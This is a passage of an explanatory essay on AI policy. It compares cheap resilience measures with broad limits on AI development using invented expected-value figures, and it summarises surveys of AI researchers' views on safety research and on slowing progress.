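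Some advocates of slowing AI development have first asked for the tools to do it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement by employees of AI companies that prompted Fist and Khan's recommendations, had 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development across all the leading companies. This would let governments slow development later without committing them to do so. Money spent on these tools would be largely wasted if human-level AI came late, though the ability to check what is running in a data centre might have other uses. Without the tools, governments facing its early arrival could choose only between an agreement they couldn't verify and no agreement. One signatory warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

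### When harmless measures are too weak

Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but a policy can pass that test and still do far too little if the risk is high. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units and a government can choose only one of two options. A package of resilience measures costs 1 unit and removes a fifth of the risk, while a broad limit costs 20 units and removes three fifths.

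If the risk is 0.1%, the expected loss is 10 units. The package then saves 2 units, a net gain of 1, and the limit saves 6, a net loss of 14. If the risk is 5%, the package has a net gain of 99 and the limit 280. The package is worth having in both cases, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor favor it. But a government that chooses only the package gives up 181 units if the risk is 5%, compared with the 15 it would give up by choosing the limit if the risk is 0.1%. With these invented figures, the limit is the better choice whenever the risk is above about 0.5%.

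The result depends on how well the limit works. If it removes only a quarter of the risk, its gain at 5% falls to 105, hardly better than the package. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI would probably increase the risk by concentrating the technology in a few hands and leaving everyone else with weaker defences. If they are right, the limit is worse at every level of risk and at every date. For supporters of restrictions, evidence that they would work is therefore at least as important as a higher probability of catastrophe.

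Triggers are a partial solution. A government can adopt the package and prepare the limit now, then impose the limit only if tests show that the risk has risen. This fails if the danger arrives without measurable warning, so people who fear that most are consistent in wanting limits sooner.

### What AI researchers want

AI researchers agree much more about safety research than about slowing AI development. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 49% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research higher priority, rising to 69% by 2022. Grace and colleagues found the same broad agreement in 2023. People can hold this view without expecting disaster. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

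In the same survey, about 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress and the rest chose the current speed. So in 2023 no majority preferred slowing down, even though a large majority wanted more safety research.

A University College London survey asked a different question and found more caution. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 40% of its respondents thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should. The 40% may include people who were happy with the current speed, so the figure doesn't show how many wanted a slowdown. The team also asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats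 were not the main concern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the answers.

By November 2026, according to Sandle, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That would be a large change from 2023 if the questions and respondents were similar in both surveys. The figure doesn't establish what most of the field thinks, because support for a slowdown will be far higher in a survey of people recruited at safety workshops than in one sent to everybody who has published at NeurIPS. It also combines people who would accept slightly slower releases with people who want development to end. A government could satisfy many of the first group with tests and triggers, but the second group would be almost as worried as before.
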